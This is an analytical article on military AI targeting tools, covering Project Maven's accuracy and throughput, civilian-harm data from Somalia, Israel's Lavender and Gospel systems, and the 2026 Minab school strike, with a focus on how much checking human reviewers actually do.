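In its first years, Maven often failed at its basic task. Microsoft found it so hard to sort objects into fine categories that one early version used only two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, sometimes from very few pixels. An algorithm that labels someone only as a "person" is little help in meeting the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

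Special operations troops in Somalia received some of the first algorithms but found them useless and disconnected them, according to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare. They later found some use for the software with a contractor's help. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

A tool with that error rate can still be useful if a screener can check each detection by glancing at the video. It is much more dangerous when the user sees only a dot on a map.

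The best-known comparison of soldiers with Maven's algorithm comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article that Manson wrote after visiting the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. There is no matching figure for soldiers working with the algorithm, so the comparison can't show augmentation or synergy. It does suggest that letting the algorithm identify tanks on its own would have been a mistake.

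When American staff began using Maven to help Ukraine in early 2022, the algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks. The staff gathered more satellite images and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv. Results improved. In one case the Americans pointed out what they believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

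Newer figures are hard to find. According to Manson, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025 that Maven algorithms, adapted for use on drones, could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The models used against Iran in 2026 may be far better than the 2024 figures suggest, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon does not appear to have published an accuracy rate for them.

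### Speed and volume in 2026

Most of the published numbers since then are about scale.

| Who made the claim | Claim |
|---|---|
| Official: James Mazol, Pentagon research and engineering | Users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September |
| Official: Cameron Stanley, Pentagon AI chief | Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days |
| Official: Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA | Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour |
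| Company: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | One person did in two weeks what 50 to 100 people did in six months in 2003, for twice as many targets |
| Reporting: Manson | The system went from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day after the addition of language models |

The first two figures come from Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Manson reported just over 25,000 accounts in March, well below Mazol's figure for January, so the two may have counted users differently.

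Sankar's claim would mean that each person handled targets at least 1,300 times faster than in 2003, yet he summed it up as making service members "50 times more productive than the adversary". He also put the staff for the 2003 war at 50 to 100, while Probasco put it at over 2,000. They may have meant different jobs, since Sankar was talking about planning before the war and Probasco about a cell that dealt with urgent targets. Without definitions, a buyer cannot tell from either claim how many fewer staff they would need with Maven.

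GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's figures. The rise to 5,000 has the same weakness, because "processing" a target could mean anything from detecting it to approving a strike. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days. If Maven could really process 5,000, processing speed did not limit the number of strikes, and staff could have spent longer checking each target without striking fewer.

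If one person needs five minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets a day would occupy about ten people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would occupy about 52. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. At that rate, each person in a 20-person cell doing nothing else would have 72 seconds per decision.

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was initially sceptical of the system but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This looks like automation bias, but it could also be calibrated reliance if he had learned from experience that these detections were nearly always right. One person's account isn't enough to tell which it was.

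The military could find out by mixing known false targets into an exercise, much as Bono planted errors in his email trial, and recording how many each targeter accepted and how quickly. A commander would learn more from those results than from the number of targets processed.

### The case its commanders and designers make

Maven's supporters argue that war was already full of mistakes without it. Manson says the US had enormous firepower but could not always direct it to the right place. Probasco describes how staff without Maven collect data, match weapons to targets and ask permission by hand, and can make errors at each step. Army units that coordinate fire also lack easy access to satellite images. Software that combines these steps and images could prevent a strike based on an old map or a mistyped coordinate.

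Cukor also made a moral argument. He persuaded Clarifai's leaders that AI would make war more precise by helping people do their jobs better, though some of the company's staff did not want to work on the project. He introduced Manson to others who were troubled by past errors and wanted to avoid more. Palantir still argues that its technology protects civilians.

Commanders emphasise the time AI saves. US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, told Manson that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Slow decisions could lead to American deaths in a war with China, the conflict that most worried the project's founders. Stanley adds that AI helps leaders make better decisions as well as faster ones.

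The argument that Maven increases speed is well supported, though the exact figures are doubtful. The argument that it improves accuracy and protects civilians is plausible, but its supporters have not published a comparison of strikes with and without Maven. The Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

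In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to test the claim about civilians with older data. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published the analysis in November 2026 with The Intercept, an American news site. The Pentagon has kept secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi compared all alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017. The first three rows of the table are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of his article, and the last row follows from them.

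| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. A higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% (9 of 64) to about 20% (31 of 153), but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

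Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they can't show that AI increased harm. He acknowledges that other factors contributed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also started using private contractors more.

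These changes could explain the whole increase. Airwars counted 276 US strikes and ground operations in Somalia during Trump's first term, compared with 67 under George W. Bush and Barack Obama combined, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. The rules changed before December 2017, so the "before" period includes months under the looser rules.

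Maven may have added to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. If it did, measuring only deaths per strike would miss part of its effect, while measuring total deaths would attribute the effect of a policy change to Maven. Troops in Somalia also disconnected the early software for a while, so some strikes in the "after" period probably had no help from AI.

Record-keeping also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. If later researchers searched local reports more thoroughly, recorded harm could have risen without any change in actual harm.

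A stronger study would compare Somalia with a place that had the same change in rules but no Maven. Parts of Yemen might qualify, because the administration loosened the rules there at about the same time. Researchers would first have to confirm that Maven was not used there. Better still, the Pentagon could let independent investigators see which strikes had relied on an AI detection and compare them with similar strikes that had not.

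Shabibi's article includes a reply from Palantir, which said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but none from the Pentagon. US Africa Command, which is responsible for operations in Somalia, had disputed Airwars' earlier figures. In early 2020 it maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 strike (Somaliland Current's *New data shows the U.S. military is severely undercounting civilian casualties*). A spokesman told The Intercept (2020) that the command was reassessing several past strikes in light of Airwars' records.

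Part of the gap may come from how the military defines combatants. A command document and a former special operations commander's remarks, both in The Intercept (2019), suggest that the military may have counted all men of fighting age as combatants. If so, a targeting tool would look more accurate in official figures than in Airwars' figures for the same strikes.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which AI's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

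If Barakat is telling the truth, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came afterwards, when people decided that the vehicle was a threat. More accurate detection would not have prevented that mistake, but information about who was inside might have.

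## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems

The Israeli military's Lavender system rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, according to officers who used it. A second system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), suggests buildings to attack.

Public knowledge of both systems comes mainly from anonymous testimony in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the fullest account of the Lavender system, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The military disputes much of what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the military gives them access to the systems.

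### What each system is said to do

The Gospel, the more obscure of the two systems, helps build target profiles of fixed sites, according to a 2025 yearbook article from IEMed, a Mediterranean research institute. The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes him as saying that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. This compares a day of war with whole years, and it does not show how many of the 100 targets were sound.

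Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on the system in June 2026. In an interview, Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The military supplies data on a small number of confirmed militants.
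2. The software looks for patterns in their phone locations, messages, payments, movements and family ties.
3. It measures how closely everyone else resembles them and turns the resemblance into a score.
4. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

This method learns from known militants and a large unlabelled population, without a set of confirmed civilians. A militant's brother or landlord may share many of his contacts and places, and so receive a high score without belonging to any armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its analysis described methods that treat shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious. Displaced families often change phones and addresses too. Human Rights Watch said it could not fully establish what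 data Lavender used.

A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender had flagged and helped the military bomb them once they had entered their families' homes, according to Abraham's sources.

### 37,000 names and 20 seconds

Abraham's sources said Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The sources also said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from the intelligence unit's check of a random sample, after which the military approved extensive use.

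If all three figures hold across the whole list, the review took

$$37{,}000 \times 20\text{ seconds} \approx 206\text{ hours},$$

or about 26 eight-hour shifts for one person, and about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The 206-hour total depends on every flagged person having received exactly one review, at the pace one officer described. The estimate of 3,700 depends on the sample being representative of the whole list. If checkers had looked at 300 names and found 30 wrong, sampling error alone would mean the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 5,200. The error rate could also have changed later, as the fighting forced people to move or if someone lowered the threshold. The 3,700 figure is an estimate of people wrongly flagged, not wrongly killed, because the sources did not say how many people on the list the military attacked.

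The 10% error rate also doesn't show whether Lavender made identification better or worse, because there is no comparable figure for analysts who identified militants by hand.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and IDF directives, and commanders then weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

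An unnamed military source gave more detail in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He described five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and reassessment if new information arrives. At the first stage, an officer who is not an analyst verifies the data before designating a target. The source said that AI tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target.

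Some of the IDF's statements are compatible with the testimony of the officers Abraham interviewed. In June 2024 the IDF published an explanation of both systems, in which it took press reports to mean that AI selected targets autonomously (IDF, 2024). In September 2026 it again said that only people select and approve strikes. The officers also described people approving the strikes, but complained that the approval involved hardly any checking.

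The IDF says it has no AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. Woodcock and Rehak describe a tool that scores how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Such a score is a prediction of this kind, so either their description or the IDF's denial must be wrong.

### Formal approval and substantive review

Formal approval by an authorised person counts as substantive review only if that person had the information, instructions and time to say no when the machine was wrong. The two sides disagree about whether reviewers had each of these.

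| | Abraham's officers | The military |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Raw intelligence existed, but they did not have to examine it | Analysts examine each target independently |
| Question | Mainly whether the person was male | Whether the person meets the legal definition of a target |
| Time | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Several stages of review, with no length given |

The most important part of the review is the question the officer has to answer. Confirming that a target is male can remove women flagged by mistake, but it cannot distinguish a militant from his brother. Suppose 500 of the 3,700 people flagged by mistake were women. The check would remove them but leave the 3,200 men, even if the officer spent an hour on each person.

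TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the officer at greater length. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty reviews at that speed take 20 minutes. He may have had many other duties, but the number of names doesn't by itself explain why he gave each so little time. The instructions Abraham reports explain it better, since they gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone.

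If so, automation bias does not fully explain this, because an officer whose superiors tell him to check only one thing may be following orders. Experiments on automation bias, such as the one on aircraft identification, measure it in people who are free to reject the advice.

This speed was apparently in demand. Abraham reports that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name in 2021. The book promised "synergy" and proposed a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets in wartime, to remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. Software can find targets faster without weakening any safeguard, but removing the bottleneck in approving them means removing the human check.

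A more thorough check would have taken far more time. At ten minutes a name, checking 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. That is a lot of work for an army at war, but a large intelligence service could manage it, and an army that could not spare the people could have attacked fewer targets.

Later stages of the military's process could have caught mistakes that a 20-second review missed, but only if someone re-examined the identification. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about the F/A-18 had probably made the same mistake. A lawyer whose file describes a man as a Hamas operative can assess the risk to his neighbours, but needs the underlying evidence to discover that the description is wrong. The JNS source says that lawyers review the intelligence, but doesn't say how much of it they see.

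Outsiders could learn a great deal from the share of Lavender's suggestions that reviewers rejected. If about 10% of the names were wrong and reviewers rejected almost none, the reviewers and the tool together were about as accurate as the tool alone. A rejection rate well above 10% would support the military's account, provided that most of the rejected names were wrong.

### Errors and choices

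Lavender's mistakes come from the tool and its data, but people decided how many mistakes to accept, whom to attack and how many bystanders could be killed.

Lowering the threshold for flagging someone as a militant always produces more targets, but the added people resemble known militants less. In an invented example, a strict threshold flags 20,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, 16% of them wrongly. The error rate for the whole list is about 10%, but the added names are wrong about three times as often as the first ones. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer's testimony that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. For software that sorts reports, the best threshold flags as many items as analysts can read. If the testimony is right, the military instead shortened its reviews to get through a longer list.

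Abraham's sources said that the military preferred to attack targets at home, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there. Two sources said that early in the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. TRT World cites three sources as saying that the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive weapons.

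A perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed those choices. Suppose the military bombs 100 homes, each containing the target and five relatives, and everyone dies. If ten of the targets are not militants, 510 civilians die. Perfect identification would spare those ten homes and reduce civilian deaths to 450, about 12% fewer. Attacking the same men away from their families could save many more civilians, though some of the men would escape and others might be near other civilians.

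In the opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI supplied the means for killing on this scale. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. According to that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

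The exchange supports the view that a shortage of approved targets was holding back the bombing. But Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. A government willing to bomb without targets might have caused similar destruction without AI. It is also unclear from the count of 15,000 how many targets came from Lavender or the Gospel, or how many of those targets analysts would have found anyway.

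### What the law requires

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to do everything feasible to verify a target. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Human Rights Watch wrote more cautiously in 2024 that the tools risked violations.

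The law sets no permitted error rate, so a list that is 10% wrong is not unlawful for that reason alone. It is harder to judge whether more checking was feasible. The Patriot crew had about a minute and believed a missile was coming at it. There is usually more time when the target is a man asleep at home, and if the military could follow him there, it could often have kept watching while someone examined the evidence. He might disappear into a tunnel or return to the fighting, which would justify haste in some cases, but hardly a general rule of checking each target for 20 seconds.

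The IDF argues that, under the law, commanders are judged on the information they had before a strike, not on its results. This is correct, but commanders must still seek the information available to them. The IDF also holds that anyone identified as a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. The lawfulness of a strike then depends mostly on whether the target is a member. Being close to an armed group does not by itself make someone a lawful target, but Woodcock says that Lavender's score reflects "closeness" to armed groups as well as membership.

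A wrong identification also undermines the later proportionality assessment. A commander may accept civilian deaths for the military advantage he expects from killing a militant, but if the target is not a militant, the strike does not bring that advantage.

Ben Daniel objects that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals little when an army produces thousands of targets. A lawyer reviewing a single file cannot see the error rate of the whole list. But lawyers could review the decision to rely on a list with a known error rate, including what checks that decision required and whether better ones were feasible.

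### The film and the 2026 responses

In the September 2026 documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviewing 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. These soldiers may include some of the six officers from the 2024 article, because Abraham also wrote that article, and he and Szor had already published some of the film's testimony in news reports. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, which the IDF denies. The soldiers' accounts of how the military selected targets could be accurate even if that conclusion is wrong.

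At first the IDF said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. The filmmakers say they verified the identities and that editors at The Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the material. After seeing the film, the IDF issued a ten-page response. Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the IDF said the interviewees usually described only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest. This is a good reason to be cautious about their claims on final approvals, but a weaker objection to their account of Lavender, since intelligence staff identify people in the early stages.

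According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the IDF also said the film had confused permission to kill a certain number of civilians with thresholds above which a more senior commander must decide. It said the real thresholds were "much lower" than the film claimed, but did not disclose them. These differ because a senior commander can refuse a strike. But a threshold also determines which strikes a more junior commander can approve alone, so its level affects how much scrutiny expected civilian deaths receive before a strike.

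The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, but in these responses it does not say how many involved a person Lavender had flagged. The chief of staff has also asked the military's top lawyer to examine legal measures against the filmmakers, a request that may discourage other soldiers from speaking. Better evidence would have to come from the military's directives in force in October 2023 and its logs of what reviewers opened, how long they took and which names they rejected.

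## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American targeting data still classified it as a Guard facility. UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

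The fullest public account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It describes two Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the building and its grounds. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building by then, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

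There is no final death toll, and the published figures differ:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said within days that the strike had killed 150 students, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.
- Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, and cites UN and Iranian officials.
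- The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives at least 175, and a letter from Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), gives 175, including 120 children.

An Iranian-American journalist objected in March that every casualty figure came from the Iranian government, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). That objection is weaker now. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that Airwars has since documented the victims' names and ages and counts more than 100 schoolchildren among them.

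### The investigations

President Trump at first blamed Iran. By mid-March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. A White House spokesperson had promised on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA (2026).

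Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. In late November the causes of the strike still had no official explanation, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarised an article in The Atlantic. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

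Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he hands it over. A House provision would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completing it, which gives Congress little leverage while the Pentagon says the work is incomplete.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September, is the only official body to have published findings. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In its view, the failure to update and verify the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the US knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

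The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts describe only a fixed building on an old list. Both could be true if planners expected to find the commander in a building they thought belonged to the Guard. The Pentagon would have to publish its report to settle the point.

### How staff review a site on an old list

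Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the US military usually handles a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance. His sources are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Together with Bloomberg's account, they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Analysts use intelligence and satellite images to put a site on a target list, which Central Command has maintained for decades and military lawyers can examine.
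2. Before an operation, staff feed candidate sites into the Maven Smart System and compare them with the operation's aims. This took hours in earlier wars. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of it in several minutes.
3. Imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders review the proposed targets. Specialists in preventing civilian harm may review them too, which had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory.
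4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers confirm that each target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can send it for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes.

Albergotti's sources described common practice, so the Minab target may not have gone through every step as described. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for the computer comparison.

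Each step offered a chance to find out that the building was a school.

| Where someone could have caught it | What there was to find | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new satellite images | A wall between school and base, built between 2013 and 2016; a separate entrance; by 2018, painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Nobody corrected the classification | Livingstone; Los Angeles Times |
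| An analyst's note | Remarks from 2019 on the changes to the site | The analyst logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database | Los Angeles Times |
| Public information | The school's website, its label on online maps and an entry in a business listing | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the targeting data | The Week; Albergotti |
| Civilian-harm review | Signs of civilian use | No specialist looked at the site | Los Angeles Times |
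| Final check | Up-to-date images | Reviewers let the target through | Albergotti |

The 2019 note matters most because it shows that the people involved were able to notice the change. An analyst saw it seven years before the strike, but the observation never reached the database used in targeting.

The final reviewers' job was harder than it appears from the table. Someone who sees only a current image labelled "Revolutionary Guard" has little reason to wonder about one more wall, and a football pitch could belong to a barracks. The play markings are harder to reconcile with a military site, but a reviewer would have to look for them. A second look adds little if it starts from the same wrong information as the first, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

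### Human error, haste or too much trust in software

Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had put the compound on the list long before and that others had failed to notice that part of it had become a school. The military was using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knew. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this error, since closer analysis of the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

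The first part of this argument is well supported. The preliminary inquiry also blamed outdated data, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting that The Week summarised. The claim that AI would have noticed is more speculative. Software that compares images can find a new wall, but many walls and buildings go up on a military base in ten years, and few of them indicate a school. The internet search is the better example, because the building was identifiable from the school's website. Nobody has published a test of either method on the Minab site.

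Critics of military AI put more weight on speed and volume. In the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) argues that a person may approve a strike without really judging it once a system has shaped their view of the situation and shortened the time available. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg support part of this argument. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to finalise the targets.

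Haste can explain why the last reviewers missed the school, but not why the entry was wrong. The classification had been out of date for about ten years, and for most of that time there was no such deadline. The Patriot crew believed the enemy was forcing it to decide quickly, but in Minab the United States chose the date of the attack, and the target was a fixed building.

Staffing probably mattered as much as speed. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. If a specialist needed half an hour to check a target for schools, hospitals and homes, a thousand targets would take ten people just over six working days and one person about three months. But commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so a larger team might not have seen the target list either. Bloomberg's sources did not know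 whether the team's review would have raised doubts about the school.

The third explanation is that staff trusted the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Investigation officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected this of the AI in Maven and relied on it too much. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

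The Washington Post reported that the military used Maven to suggest targets, supply coordinates and rank targets by importance, but not that Maven had nominated the school. According to Gupta, a former senior defence official warned the paper against assuming it had, since the site had probably been on American lists for years. Bloomberg later reported that staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and that it "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. That wording leaves open whether the software or people raised the site's priority. In either case, the site had been misclassified before Maven processed it.

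These explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, the plan left little time to discover this, and some of those who might have checked believed the software was checking for them. In Albergotti's own article, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warns that relying on machine output could cut short human review. The dispute over whether to blame "AI" or "humans" is mostly about how much weight each explanation deserves, and only the full investigation could show that.

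### A check that nobody had the job of making

Even if no algorithm made an error, the strike was a failure of human-machine teaming. Software that compares satellite images existed, and according to Albergotti, reviewers could request it but were supposed to do so only after noticing an anomaly. The software's advantage is that it finds changes people overlook, so requiring a person to notice something first removes most of that advantage.

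A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that 1,000 old targets include ten that have since become schools, clinics or homes. Reviewers who see only current images suspect two of the ten and send those two for software comparison. Even perfect software can then catch no more than two. Now suppose the military instead runs the comparison on all 1,000 targets, using mediocre software that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 200 others because military bases also change over time. Reviewers then have 208 sites to examine, which at 15 minutes each takes 52 hours, or one day for six or seven people.

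The same software therefore finds four times as many mistakes when its use is routine. Routine use also produces many false alarms, but each wastes a few minutes, while a missed mistake can lead to the destruction of a school. A military that could not spare the seven people could postpone the least urgent flagged targets.

If the investigation officials are right, Maven also lacked predictability in Johnson and Vera's sense, because some of its users expected a warning that Palantir says it was never responsible for providing. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often form expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir had employees with security clearances inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and they were well placed to correct this misunderstanding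 if anyone knew of it.

Next to each target, Maven could show the date when someone last confirmed what the building was for, the dates of the images they used, and whether anyone had compared those images with newer ones. The entry "use last confirmed 2013" would have given a reviewer a reason to look, though it would not have identified the school. Without such an entry, a reviewer who sees no warning cannot tell whether the software checked the site and found nothing wrong or never checked it.

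### Changes since the strike

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results, and that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The head of Central Command has given the usual assurance that people will always make the final decision to fire. As far as anyone has reported, people did make that decision in Minab, but this did not prevent the strike on the school because they were wrong about the building.

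Slowing the final approval might not have helped either. Staff can do most of the authentication for a fixed target long before a war, by giving each entry on the target list an expiry date and removing expired entries until someone confirms them again. The time pressure the witnesses described is harder to avoid with moving targets, which staff may have to verify within minutes.

The main known change since the strike is that Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that at least part of the missing check was technically feasible, but one anonymous account doesn't show how many stale targets the functions find or miss.

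The new functions could also make the original misunderstanding worse. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to warn them now have good reason to expect it, and may look less closely at targets it does not flag, much as the analysts in Bono's trial missed more malicious emails when the tool had cleared them. The re-examination can also use only information that reaches the platform, so it could not have used the 2019 note unless someone had first connected the system where the analyst wrote it.

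Changes on the human side have been smaller. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October with technical experts and foreign allies. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is working to improve. But according to the lawmakers' letter of 8 October, the command had one full-time employee working on civilian harm, the same number as on the day of the strike.

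## What experiments in many fields say about human-AI combinations

The Pentagon has not published any comparison of targeting staff using Maven with the same staff, or the same software, working alone. In other fields, researchers have made such comparisons hundreds of times, with doctors, students and people recruited online. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average over many experiments. They included only papers that reported scores for people alone, the AI system alone and the two together, and found 74 from January 2020 to June 2023, covering 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured several outcomes, so the analysis includes 370 comparisons.

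### What the average pair achieved

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes or marks out of seven. To average the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely participants' scores spread around their average), with a correction for small experiments. If the standard deviation on a test is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

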